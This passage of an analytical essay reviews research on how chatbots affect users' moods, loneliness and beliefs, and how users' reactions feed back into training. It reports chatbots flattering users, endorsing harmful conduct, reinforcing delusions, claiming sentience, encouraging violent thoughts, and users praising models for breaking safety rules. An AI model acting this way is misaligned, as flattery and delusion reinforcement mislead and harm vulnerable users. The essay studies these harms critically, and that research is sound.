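But Metko also reports that negative mood fell in both the chatbot group and the human group relative to the journal group. Positive mood improved only with a human partner. So over two weeks, a supportive chatbot seems to have eased bad moods more than journaling, a reasonable alternative, but had no detectable effect on loneliness. This is the best evidence here that a general-purpose model can improve mood beyond a single conversation, and it is evidence against amplification of negative moods. However, the chatbot had instructions to be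 positive and might have helped less if it had matched each student's gloom.

The evidence is stronger for chatbots made for therapy. Hopkins and colleagues cite two meta-analyses of randomised trials, which suggest that these chatbots may improve symptoms of depression and anxiety. They caution that this evidence concerns tools designed and tested for treatment, whereas most people use ChatGPT or something like it.

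Momentary relief is easier to find. Ruo-Ning Li, one of the researchers on the student trial, told 404 Media that people do feel better if you ask about loneliness or connection right after a conversation with a chatbot. She said "making people feel momentarily happy is not that hard" and compared it to eating candy. The comparison is a little unfair, because even an hour of relief matters to someone who is miserable at 2 a.m. with nobody awake to talk to. But the longer trials cast doubt on whether these hours add up to make people less lonely.

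### Advice that people act on

Chatbots can also affect people's feelings through the advice they give. If our bank customer moves her savings at a chatbot's suggestion, she may feel better or worse a month later because of where her savings are, whatever the chatbot's tone. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots, cites a 2025 finding by Luettgau and colleagues that people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. It also describes an experiment on moral advice in which people seldom adopted an AI's recommendations if the AI justified them badly.

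In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, how much people relied on the chatbot depended more on the topic of conversation than on the chatbot's friendliness. Reliance included acting on the chatbot's advice, using its information and wanting to discuss problems with it between sessions. People who talked about emotional matters scored almost nine points higher on a 100-point scale than those who talked about policy, and the gap grew over the month. Friendliness added less than three points. People who bring their feelings to a chatbot may therefore be the most open to being led by it, even when it isn't especially warm.

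### Being told you're right

Cheng and colleagues studied what happens when that advice is sycophantic. In their *Science* paper, they first tested 11 leading models on requests for advice, on Reddit posts where other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and on statements about harmful conduct such as forging a signature. They measured how often a model affirmed what the person had done or planned to do, counting only replies that took an explicit position.

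The models affirmed people 49% more often than humans did. That figure seems to be in percentage points, since it matches the average of the results for the three collections. On requests for advice, the models were 48% above a human rate of 39%. They took the poster's side in 51% of the Reddit cases, compared with 0% for humans, and endorsed 47% of the harmful statements. (The human rate for the Reddit posts is zero because the researchers picked posts with that verdict, and a relative increase from zero is undefined.)

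Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. Two used imagined disputes. One of these was the experiment that varied style as well as stance. In the other, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had, though an AI wrote all the replies. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table gives the effect of an endorsing reply compared with a disapproving one, in points on a seven-point scale.

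| Experiment | Participants | Conviction of being right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral style | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined dispute, "human" or "AI" source | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Own conflict, live conversation | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest in the live conversation, the experiment most like ordinary use. That's to be expected, since people know far more about their own quarrels than about one they have just read, and a live chat can drift off topic. A full point is still a large effect for one conversation. Among people who had received disapproving replies, 75% apologised or admitted fault in their letters to the other party in the dispute, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement.

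Participants rated the replies of the chatbot that agreed with them about 9–15% higher in quality and trusted it more. In both the live conversation and the experiment on style, they were also 13% more inclined to return to it with similar questions. Telling people that a reply came from an AI lowered their opinion of the reply but didn't significantly weaken its influence on them. Many described the agreeable chatbot as "objective" or "fair", and in the experiment on sources, it had more influence on people who saw it that way.

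The experiments can't show how much of this is amplification, because they had no group that talked to nobody and no neutral chatbot. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies, but participants often read them as agreement. So we know the difference between being endorsed and being criticized, but not where people would have stood if left alone. Endorsement may have raised conviction by a full point, or criticism may have lowered it by a full point while endorsement did nothing. Both would produce the same result in the table. The comparison is still useful for a developer choosing between the two kinds of chatbot, but it doesn't show whether a chatbot makes people more stubborn than they already were.

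The experiments also measured judgements and intentions, which can change independently of mood. If a chatbot tells our bank customer that she is right about the managers, she might calm down because she no longer has to argue her case, or stay angry for a week because she is now surer that they're thieves. A chatbot that calls her unfair could make her both less sure of herself and furious. Willingness to apologise after a quarrel is probably connected with anger, but we can't tell from these results how strongly.

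### Millions of conversations, few of them emotional

In trials, researchers tell participants when to chat and sometimes what to chat about. Data from ordinary use avoids that problem but lacks random assignment. Phang and colleagues ran classifiers over more than three million ChatGPT conversations, without any human reading them, and also surveyed users. They focused on Advanced Voice Mode, ChatGPT's live voice feature, and compared a random sample of its users with "power users", who were among its 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day.

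Emotional conversation was rare for most people, even among power users. The typical power user showed most of the emotional cues that the classifiers tracked in fewer than 1% of conversations. Only the top tenth showed the cues regularly, and a small number of users showed them in more than half of their conversations. In a separate count of about 400,000 conversations, most cues appeared 3–10 times as often in voice as in text, so people who only type would show them even less often.

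The researchers also tracked some of the power users over time. Most cues held steady or became less common, while a small group of users showed more of them. A general rise in emotional dependence therefore looks unlikely over those months, but this doesn't show whether anyone's mood improved. A user who stops mentioning loneliness may have made friends, or may have decided that the chatbot didn't help with it and started using it for other things. Phang and colleagues say they can't separate the model's influence from that of events in people's lives.

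Their survey drew 4,076 responses. Only a minority considered ChatGPT a friend, but those who did had more conversations with emotional cues. Users in both groups reported being sensitive to changes in the model's voice or personality, and power users found such changes slightly more distressing. So a new version could affect people's moods just by being different, even if its tone were no more negative.

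Studies that follow the same people for longer link chatbot use to loneliness, as the OpenAI trial did. 404 Media reports on one in which researchers surveyed more than 2,000 people every quarter for a year. People who reported more chatbot use were lonelier later, and lonelier people later reported more chatbot use. Both effects were small and about the same size. Dunigan Folk, one of the researchers, said this was "suggestive of a negative feedback loop", but he advised against calling it a spiral because changes in people's lives could cause both the loneliness and the chatbot use.

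*Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained companionship with a chatbot to lower well-being through less contact with humans. It surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and 439 of them responded again about a year later. The researchers used a statistical correction for the missing 63%, but such corrections depend on assumptions about why people drop out. Some users may have dropped out because they felt better and lost interest in the app and the surveys, and others because they felt much worse.

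### When the words cheer up

Users' messages can become more cheerful during a conversation without the users feeling any happier. A developer that compared the tone of each user's first and last messages across millions of conversations could therefore mistake a change in writing for a change in mood.

Our bank customer opens with an accusation of theft, asks about complaint procedures, and ends with "OK thanks, I'll ring them." Any scoring of the text would show her mood improving sharply. But people tend to open with the problem, often at its worst, then move on to practical details that call for less emotional language, and they thank whoever has been helping them. She may finish just as furious as when she started, or in a worse mood because she now knows that the complaint will take eight weeks.

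Users can sound friendly even when they are sad. At the end of the trial by Kirk and colleagues, participants could choose to spend a little time saying goodbye to their chatbot, and 44% did. A classifier would probably rate those goodbyes as friendly, but the people who said goodbye reported much more sadness about the conversations ending than those who didn't, averaging 65.6 out of 100 compared with 35.9.

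Users may also copy some of the chatbot's cheerful wording, which would raise their messages' scores even if their mood hadn't improved. Conversations that go badly may be short. If the analysis only includes conversations long enough to compare the beginning with the end, it will leave out users who send one angry message and quit.

Even when someone's mood really improves during a conversation, the chatbot may not be the reason. Anger usually fades with time, so a user who complains to a chatbot for twenty minutes might have calmed down anyway. A developer could resolve most of this uncertainty by randomly varying the tone of replies and asking users how they feel, including the next day.

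### Small, brief and uneven

The measured effects on mood are small for the average person. Kirk and colleagues measured the 2.5-point lift in their trial right after a conversation and did not record how long it lasted that day. If it lasted two of sixteen waking hours, it would raise a daily user's average mood by about 0.3 points out of 100. For someone who chats once a fortnight, the effect would be too small to detect. Collective mood averages over both kinds of user, and over people who only want help with practical tasks such as spreadsheets.

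Kirk and colleagues found that people rated moderately friendly versions the most engaging and became most attached to them, while the friendliest version put people off somewhat. People rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. A single-session experiment would therefore exaggerate a warm chatbot's appeal to daily users, and it might also exaggerate the effect on their mood.

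Averages can hide large differences between people. In the same trial, 23% of participants came to miss the chatbot more while liking it less, which the researchers treat as an early sign of dependency. They estimate that for every 23 people who use a friendly chatbot instead of a cold one, one more person will show this pattern. If the conversations are also emotional, they estimate one more for every 11. The first estimate is less certain because it rests on a one-sided test (p = 0.025), which only looks for an effect in the expected direction. A more usual two-sided test would put it right at the edge of significance. Some people would also fall into the 23% by chance, since ratings vary from week to week. The evidence for the combined estimate is stronger (p = 0.002).

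A person's state at the start matters too. In the OpenAI trial, lonelier participants showed more emotional cues in their conversations. Among participants who began with high dependence and problematic use, both fell more with the engaging voice than with text. This second result is some evidence against the idea that a warm chatbot is most dangerous for the people most attached to it, though it comes from the same analysis that adjusts for time spent. Lonely people may also use chatbots differently from others, so the average effect could be near zero even if some people benefit and others get worse.

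The trials provide the least evidence about people in acute distress, partly because researchers have good reasons not to experiment on them. Hopkins and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that more than 1.2 million ChatGPT users a week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Kirk and colleagues studied a cross-section of British adults under close monitoring, and they warn that vulnerable users may suffer explicit harm that their trial would not detect.

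## Can one user and one chatbot keep intensifying each other?

A user and a chatbot can probably reinforce a false belief between them over a long conversation, although the evidence comes from simulations and a few cases in which people came to harm. There is hardly any evidence that they can do the same with a mood. Neither process needs retraining, since earlier messages and stored memory already affect each reply.

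Most of the research concerns delusions, which psychiatrists define as fixed beliefs that don't change in the face of conflicting evidence.

### How a suspicion could grow

Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) call the process bidirectional belief amplification in *Technological folie à deux*. A folie à deux is a psychiatric condition in which two people share a delusion and reinforce it in each other. The researchers argue that the user's biases matter as much as the chatbot's faults in explaining the risk.

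On the chatbot's side, the main tendencies are sycophancy and role-play, which here means adapting character and style to the conversation. Chatbots also imitate human warmth, which encourages an emotional bond. On the user's side, people give too much weight to information that fits their beliefs (confirmation bias) and reason towards conclusions they find comforting (motivated reasoning). They also tend to attribute human qualities, such as intentions, to machines.

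Suppose our bank customer writes that the managers seem to be hiding something. The chatbot agrees that the timing is suspicious. She trusts this more than the bank's statement because it fits her suspicion and seems to come from a knowledgeable friend. Her next message is more certain. That message and the chatbot's earlier agreement are both part of the next input, so the chatbot continues to act as a fellow investigator. If she also stops talking to friends who would have disagreed, she hears fewer objections. The loop would stop if the chatbot challenged her or if she discounted its agreement.

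Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026), in *Characterizing the spiral*, propose a similar "amplification spiral" that adds linguistic alignment and hyperpersonalised generation. In linguistic alignment, the chatbot reuses the user's words and sentence structures. In hyperpersonalised generation, it writes new material based on the user's history and ideas. If the customer calls the freeze "the heist", a chatbot that adopts the word is aligning with her language, and one that agrees it was robbery is being sycophantic. A chatbot that then links the freeze to a mortgage the bank once refused her has given her a reason for suspicion she hadn't thought of.

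In one such case reported in the press, a man asked ChatGPT to scan a food receipt for hidden messages, and it claimed to find references to his mother, his ex-girlfriend and intelligence agencies. A friend would probably have objected, or at least got tired of the subject, but a chatbot can keep making such claims as long as someone asks for them.

Augustin and colleagues have some evidence for each part of the spiral separately. For example, they cite an analysis of 1,319 GPT-4o conversations in which the chatbot adapted strongly to the user's first message and users gradually converged on the chatbot's language. But the analysis concerns features such as pronouns, and similar pronoun use doesn't imply a shared delusion. The researchers present the spiral as a hypothesis and accept that no reported case has established that a chatbot caused a delusion.

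### Two copies of GPT-4o-mini

Dohnány and colleagues tested their idea by simulating 300 ten-turn conversations in which OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played both the user and the chatbot. Each conversation opened with a worker wondering whether their team had left them out of lunch on purpose. The researchers gave the simulated users different levels of paranoia and gave the chatbot one of six personas, ranging from one that reinforced paranoia to one that asked questions. Another copy of GPT-4o-mini rated the paranoia in each message from 1 to 10.

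Each side's paranoia predicted the other's in the next message, with a coefficient of 0.450 from user to chatbot and 0.374 from chatbot to user, after controlling for each side's own earlier paranoia. If both coefficients are in rating points, one extra point from the user would add 0.45 to the chatbot's next reply and then about 0.17 to the user's next message. An increase that shrank this much on every round trip would soon disappear. The paranoia could keep growing only if each side also retained much of its own earlier level, so we can't tell from these two coefficients whether the conversations would escalate indefinitely.

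The simulation also can't show how a person would react. The simulated users were paranoid because they were prompted to be, and some of the chatbots had instructions that would encourage paranoia. The same model wrote both sides and rated the result, so any quirk in how it writes about paranoia would affect both the conversation and the ratings. Dohnány and colleagues acknowledge that we can learn little about human thinking from simulated users. They did show that GPT-4o-mini adapts its replies to a paranoid user in potentially unhelpful ways.

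### Chat logs from 19 people

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, analysed 391,562 real messages from 19 people. They recruited some participants through a survey advertised on social media, in public announcements and by word of mouth. Others came through referrals from journalists or through the Human Line Project, a support group for people who feel that chatbots have harmed them emotionally. They excluded logs that showed no evidence of delusions.

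After reading samples of the logs, the team wrote 28 codes for things that users or chatbots did, such as claiming that the chatbot was sentient. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then read each message with the three before it and scored each code from 0 to 10 for how well it fitted. For most codes, a score of seven or more counted as a match. In a check on 560 items, Gemini agreed with the majority of human raters 78% of the time, but the raters rejected 116 of its 299 matches. The results may therefore overstate how common these behaviors were.

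The chatbots were sycophantic in more than 70% of their messages according to the researchers' chart, or more than 80% according to their introduction. The researchers counted telling users that their ideas had grand or historic importance (37.5% of chatbot messages) as sycophantic, but also summarising what the user had just said (36.3%), which a good listener does too. Anthropic's 9% rate for people seeking personal guidance isn't comparable, because Anthropic used a much narrower definition and counted conversations rather than messages.

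After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages. It was also 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. The researchers call these figures odds ratios in a caption, which would mean that the probabilities rose by less than these multiples. If the chatbot's usual chance of a romantic message were 10%, an odds ratio of 7.4 would raise it to 45%, or 4.5 times as high. Romantic messages also tend to occur in the same conversations, so the chatbot might well have written another one even without the user's latest declaration.

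Conversations also went on more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages. Romance may have kept people talking, but people already attached to the chatbot would both write such messages and stay longer.

The cases of 19 people who came to harm show that such conversations happen and what they can look like. They can't show how common these conversations are among ordinary users, because the researchers chose people for whom things had gone wrong. There was also no comparison group of heavy users who stayed well, so the cases can't show what made these 19 people different. Chatbots might have flattered the users who stayed well just as often.

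The data are less varied than a sample of 19 users suggests, because one person supplied 31% of the messages and three supplied 57%. Where the researchers knew the model, 81% of the chats were with GPT-4o, so newer models may behave differently. In an interview quoted in *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Dupré, 2026), Moore said that chatbots seem to "encourage, or at least play a role in" these spirals, and the logs don't support a much stronger claim.

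### Who was influencing whom?

The same people's logs can help answer the narrower question of whether the chatbots influenced their users or only echoed them. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) labelled each message by whether it endorsed a delusion. About 15% of user messages did, compared with 29% of chatbot messages. They then fitted a model in which each delusional message raises the odds of later ones by an amount that fades over time.

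A version in which chatbots could influence users fitted the data significantly better than one in which they couldn't. With almost 400,000 messages, though, even a weak influence would pass that test. The estimated strengths and durations are more informative:

| Influence | Initial strength (log-odds) | Turns until half has faded |
|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 |
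| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 |
| User on their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 |

Users had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot, while the chatbot's effect on users was weaker and lasted longer. Averaged over the conversations, the largest influence was the effect of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. So a user might introduce a delusion and the chatbot might then keep it going. If that is right, starting a new conversation should help, because it removes the old replies from the input. But stored memory or the user could bring some of them back. One of Moore's participants kept pasting a ritual message into new conversations to restore the chatbot's personality.

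These estimates show which messages tended to come before which others, so they are weaker evidence of causation than an experiment would provide. Suppose a sleepless night makes someone more delusional over several hours. If the chatbot responds to the first signs in her messages, its replies could predict her later messages without having caused them. Randomly varying how a chatbot responds to people with delusions would settle whether its replies make the delusions worse, but Mehta and colleagues consider such an experiment unethical.

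### Even a perfectly rational user

Careful reasoning may not prevent such a spiral. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which a user who reasons perfectly from what she is told can still become almost certain of something false.

In each round, the user says whether she thinks a claim is true, and the chatbot replies with a piece of evidence. When the chatbot is impartial, it truthfully reports a random piece of evidence. When it is sycophantic, it picks whichever piece best supports what she just said, or invents one. The user assumes that every reply is impartial and updates her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

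Suppose the managers are honest, but our customer thinks they are equally likely to be honest or thieves. With the probabilities that Chandra and colleagues used, a piece of evidence points to theft 60% of the time if the managers are thieves and 40% of the time if they aren't. Each reply that points to theft therefore multiplies the odds she assigns to theft by 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5.

| Replies in a row that support theft | Odds of theft | Her confidence in theft |
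|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 5 | 7.6 to 1 | 88% |
| 10 | 58 to 1 | 98% |
| 12 | 130 to 1 | 99% |

In the first ten replies, an impartial chatbot would typically give her about four for theft and six against, which would leave her 31% confident that there was theft. With a sycophantic chatbot, she becomes more likely to voice her suspicion as it grows, which makes the chatbot more likely to confirm it. If she had started by defending the managers, the same chatbot could have made her certain, correctly, that they had not stolen anything.

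Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. Users almost never reached 99% confidence in the falsehood with an impartial chatbot, but half did when every reply was sycophantic. Even one sycophantic reply in ten made a significant difference. A chatbot that invented evidence at random misled fewer users than one that invented evidence to support their opinions, so sycophancy adds to the harm of making things up. Restricting the chatbot to true statements helped but didn't solve the problem, because it could still select which truths to mention.

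The model's user is rational in a rather narrow sense, because she treats every reply as new evidence about the world, when a real chatbot may only be rephrasing what she told it. A user who noticed this would stop updating her beliefs. The model shows that people can be misled without reasoning badly, but it doesn't show how real users are misled.

### Why a warning isn't enough

Suppose someone warns the customer that half of the chatbot's replies are sycophantic. If she voices her suspicion every time, she should expect a supporting reply 80% of the time if the managers are thieves and 70% of the time if they're honest. Each supporting reply then multiplies her odds that they're thieves by only 8/7, or about 1.14, so she would need 35 in a row to reach 99% confidence instead of 12.

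But a realistic warning wouldn't include the exact rate of flattery. A flattering chatbot would agree with her, and so would an honest one if she were right, so she can't tell from agreement alone which kind she is using. If she underestimates the flattery, she will still count some of it as evidence.

In Chandra and colleagues' study, users who were warned that the chatbot might be sycophantic had to work out during the conversation how often it was. They became certain of something false much less often than unwarned users did. But when between 10% and 50% of the replies were sycophantic, they still did so more often than users of an impartial chatbot. Above 50%, the sycophancy was obvious enough for them to discount it. It was harder to detect when the chatbot used only true statements.

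The remaining risk is small for someone this careful. By the rules of probability, no more than about one in a hundred of these warned users could ever reach 99% confidence in the falsehood, averaged over the rates of sycophancy they consider possible. Real people may do worse. Chandra and colleagues describe two men, Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, who came to suspect their chatbots of sycophancy but continued to spiral.

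### Anger doesn't add up like evidence

The loop in these studies concerns beliefs, and moods may behave differently. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du and Xie, 2025) distinguishes sycophancy about facts, judgements and feelings. For example, a chatbot could agree with the customer that no court ordered the freeze, agree that the managers are wicked, or validate her fury.

In the rational-user model, the effect of replies doesn't fade, so twelve supporting replies on Monday still count in full on Friday. Anger usually does fade, so a chatbot would have to replace what had faded before it could add any. With the companion chatbots in the Reddit screenshots, one extra point of a user's anger would come back as only about 0.11 points, even if the user absorbed all the anger in the reply. Mirroring would have to be far stronger for anger to keep growing.

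A false belief could still keep the customer angry, but a delusion can also be pleasant. Several of Moore's participants came to believe they had made great discoveries in physics or mathematics, and someone who believes that may feel wonderful while becoming more delusional.

The closest human parallel for mood is probably co-rumination, in which adolescent friends repeatedly validate each other's negative thoughts and become more anxious and depressed. Chandra and colleagues suggest extending their model to co-rumination but haven't done so. Dohnány and colleagues cite a study in which the tone of a chatbot's replies influenced users' mood ratings, which covers only the chatbot's effect on the user.

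Moore and colleagues didn't have a category for ordinary anger or sadness. Their closest category to anger was violent thoughts, which users expressed in 82 messages. The chatbot encouraged those thoughts in a third of cases according to the paper's chart, though another passage gives 17%. Either figure is alarming, but the researchers didn't measure whether the users became angrier.

### How many users are affected?

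The available estimates count different things, so their denominators matter.

| Sign of trouble | How common | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07%, or about 560,000 people | Roughly 800 million weekly ChatGPT users |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | More than 1.2 million people, or about 0.15% | The same weekly users |
| Severe "reality distortion", such as confirming a delusion | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 | 1.5 million Claude conversations |

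The first two figures come from OpenAI, and Augustin and colleagues report the first and third. A rate per conversation can't be converted into a rate per user without knowing how the conversations were spread among users. Automated detection can also miss someone who uses a euphemism for suicide, or wrongly flag someone who is writing a story. Chandra and colleagues report that the Human Line Project has documented almost 300 cases of delusional spirals, but nobody knows how many people used chatbots just as intensively and stayed well.

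Half a million people in possible crisis would matter a great deal even if they barely affected the collective mood. If 0.07% of users felt 50 points worse on a 100-point scale, the average across all users would fall by only 0.035 points. A loop inside conversations could shift the average noticeably only if a milder version affected far more people. Dohnány and colleagues think subtler belief amplification is likely in the wider population, but they don't know how common it is.

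### Which came first?

None of these counts shows that chatbots caused the crises. A person who is becoming unwell may sleep badly, withdraw from friends and want someone to talk to at night, and a chatbot is always available. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, a 2026 review, describes it as equally plausible that psychiatric vulnerability leads people to use chatbots intensively, which makes their condition worse. Earlier technologies such as radio and television also appeared in people's delusions without necessarily causing them.

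Stevie Chancellor, one of Moore's co-authors, says in Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine* that both explanations can be true. She thinks AI can start the downward spiral but doesn't create the biological conditions that make someone prone to delusions.

The harm a chatbot does also depends on the alternative. Mehta and colleagues point out that contradicting a delusion often doesn't work, even though encouraging one looks obviously bad. Without a chatbot, someone might have talked to a worried sister, posted on a conspiracy forum or told nobody.

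Individual cases rarely distinguish between these possibilities. Augustin and colleagues describe what they call the first published clinical case of new-onset psychosis associated with AI. The patient relapsed after going back to the chatbot, but had also stopped taking antipsychotic medication, which could have caused the relapse by itself.

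## How do users' moods get into training data?

A user's mood can enter training data through the text of a conversation or through their reaction to a reply, though the reaction often doesn't reveal the mood. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have terms that let them train on at least some consumer conversations. But they publish very little about which conversations they select or how much weight they give them, so it's hard to tell how much mood enters the data either way.

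| Route | What the developer records | Who or what labels it | What the next model could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings and emoji reactions | A thumbs-up, thumbs-down or heart | The user | Which replies users approve of |
| Implicit feedback | Whether the user continued, left, complained or sounded pleased | A simple rule or a language model | Which replies tend to come before that behaviour |
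| Conversations as prompts | The user's message | Reward signals, which score new replies | How to answer messages like that one |
| Conversations as example replies | The message and a reply | A reviewer or filter that picks or rewrites the reply | The reply's tone and content |
| A/B tests | Ratings, choices and usage for each version | Users, then the staff who decide | Nothing directly, but the result affects which model ships |
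| Text that returns through the web | Public posts that quote a chatbot | Often nobody | The emotional text itself |

Some human feedback has little to do with users' moods. The 2022 Interconnects newsletter post *RLHF, 'online' ML systems, and RL going mainstream* notes that developers often pay selected people to judge a model's replies. A bank freeze that infuriates several hundred thousand customers might not affect any of those workers.

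### The same thumbs-up from two people

Suppose two bank customers send a chatbot the same message: "They've locked my account and nobody will tell me why." Both get the same reply, which says they have every right to be angry and explains how to make a formal complaint. Both press thumbs-up. The first customer is relieved because she now knows what to do, while the second feels vindicated and is angrier than before because even the chatbot agrees with him.

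The developer now has two identical records, each containing a message, a reply and a rating. Training on either one makes that reply more likely, and the developer can't tell whether it is rewarding the chatbot for calming people down or for confirming their anger. The developer could tell the two cases apart if the customers wrote a later message, such as "thanks, that helps" or "I knew it".

A bad mood can also lower ratings without changing what a model learns. Suppose users normally approve of a sympathetic reply 70% of the time and a businesslike one 60% of the time. If both rates fall by 20 points during the freeze, the sympathetic reply still leads by 10 points, and training that compares the two replies would push the model in the same direction as before. The mood matters if angry users prefer the sympathetic reply more strongly, for example if they approve of it 75% of the time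 and the businesslike one only 30%. Developers could check their own records for such a change in preferences.

### Reading approval from behaviour

Asking users for ratings can interrupt them, so developers may prefer to infer approval from what users do. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) lists earlier systems that relied on users' message length, attitude, or edits to the model's text.

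These signs are ambiguous. The bank customer might close the window because she has her answer or because she has given up, and a long message might show interest or be a rant. Cheerful wording reflects mood more directly, but someone having a good day may write "great, thanks" after a mediocre answer, and a system that counts this as success credits the answer for the user's mood.

Liu and colleagues looked for feedback in two public collections of conversations, WildChat and LMSYS. WildChat users got free access to OpenAI's GPT models in exchange for sharing their logs, and mostly used them for everyday tasks. The LMSYS conversations come from Chatbot Arena, a site where people test and compare models. The researchers read 109 conversations and labelled each message after the first as praise, a complaint or neither. Complaints included rephrasing the request, saying the reply was wrong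 (with or without a correction) and asking for missing information.

Feedback was very common by this definition. In 34 randomly chosen WildChat conversations, 30 of the second messages contained feedback, as did 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onwards. In LMSYS, 43 of 74 second messages did. That share may be unusually high because the conversations came from an earlier set of feedback examples. Praise was rare in both collections.

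But a complaint in this sense doesn't imply a bad mood. One of the paper's examples is "Could you label y-axis in this plot?", which a contented user might ask. A furious user who moves on to her next question would count as giving no feedback.

### Why the signal was noisy

Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to label feedback in more conversations. When they checked it against their own labels on whole conversations, it had found only about 36% of the messages with feedback, and about 39% of the messages it flagged contained no feedback.

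Even correctly labelled praise could be a poor guide to the quality of a response, because users can give it for different reasons on different services. In each collection, the researchers compared 1,000 user messages that led to praise with 1,000 random ones, and those that led to praise were slightly more toxic. When they read some of these, they found that users tended to praise the model for going along with inappropriate requests. In LMSYS, many users were trying to get the model to break its safety rules and used praise to encourage it. In WildChat, the requests that led to praise were on average the best written, perhaps because users were pleased with good answers to hard questions.

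The researchers then trained two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, in several ways. One method, KTO, makes praised replies more likely and criticised replies less likely. The other methods trained the small models to imitate new answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote to requests whose original replies had drawn complaints. GPT-4o-mini was given either the request alone or the request and the complaint. GPT-4 scored the results on MT-Bench, a set of short questions, and WildBench, which has longer and harder ones. The table shows the scores after training on WildChat data.

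| Training | Vicuna, short questions | Mistral, short questions | Vicuna, hard questions | Mistral, hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Praise and complaints (KTO) | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers, request alone | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New answers, with the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Showing GPT-4o-mini the complaint helped on short questions but hurt on hard ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that the hard questions contain clear instructions, and that a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes may follow them less closely. With LMSYS data, showing it the complaint again hurt on hard questions but made less difference on short ones.

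In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) disagree that feedback is inherently noisy. They asked models to improve faulty replies with and without seeing the user's complaint. On real conversations, a large model fixed the issue in 89% of cases with the complaint and 70% without it. A small model fixed it in 53% with the complaint and 26% without. When only the version written with the complaint had fixed the issue, an automatic judge picked that version just 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one. Liu and colleagues also relied on automatic judges, so they may have underestimated how useful complaints are.

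I find this a fair challenge, but it doesn't settle the dispute.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues put the complaints into a prompt rather than training on them, and on real conversations the automatic check for a fix agreed only weakly with human annotators (a kappa of 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement). They also left out praise and kept only the 47.9% of complaints that a model judged relevant to everyone who might ask the same question. The filter was meant to exclude personal preferences, such as a request for a vegan version from a user who had asked for a pasta recipe. A demand that the chatbot sound angrier about the bank looks more like the vegan request than like a correction, so a developer with a similar filter might discard it.

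Neither study measured tone. A signal that does little to improve a model's answers could still change its tone, and more data wouldn't remove a consistent bias such as praise for breaking safety rules.

### Who reacts

Most replies probably never get a rating, and the people who rate may differ from those who don't. Suppose 10% of users are angry and rate 5% of the replies they get, while the other 90% are calm and rate 1%. If everyone receives the same number of replies, 1.4% of all replies get rated, 0.5% by angry users. Angry users then supply about 36% of the ratings, which would make the user population look much angrier to the developer than it is. Ratings could also underrepresent angry users, if they tend to leave without rating while contented users stay to give a thumbs-up.

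Implicit feedback also has a selection problem, because users who get a good answer straight away may leave without replying, while those who get a bad one have a reason to write again. This may partly explain why nearly all the later messages in WildChat contained feedback.

Users' feedback depends on their purpose as well as their mood. Someone testing models on Chatbot Arena, someone trying to break a chatbot's rules and someone asking about a frozen account may all type "good answer" for different reasons. If a developer pools their reactions, the average depends on how many of each kind of user there are.

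### Angry messages as practice material

If a developer reuses customers' messages as prompts, a week when more customers are angry gives the model more practice responding to anger. Whether it learns to soothe them or echo their anger depends on how the reward signals score its new replies.

If the developer uses the original reply as an example, the model learns to imitate it, including any anger that the old model picked up from the customer. This is a more direct route for emotional tone, but it may still be a weak one. When users' anger changed in the Reddit screenshots, their companion chatbots' anger changed only about a tenth as much.

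Human reviewers can also change what a model learns from a chat. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, reviewers read a subset of chats, judge whether replies were low-quality, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones, which Google uses to improve its models. If a user is panicking about their bank, a reviewer who has no account there may write a calmer reply than the original. Developers can also use emotional conversations to train a model out of a habit. Anthropic, for example, based artificial conversations on users' pushback to make Claude less sycophantic.

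Meta says labels on its training data might include sentiment. A sentiment label would come close to recording the mood itself. But Meta doesn't say whether it labels chatbot conversations this way, or whether it would use the labels to remove angry text, balance it with other text or teach a model to recognise anger.

### Choosing a version, and text that comes back

OpenAI released the April 2025 GPT-4o update because users in its A/B test liked it, despite some expert testers' doubts. Such a test assigns users to versions at random, which spreads angry users evenly between them, so a week when more users are angry doesn't by itself favour either version. But it can change the result if angry users prefer one version.

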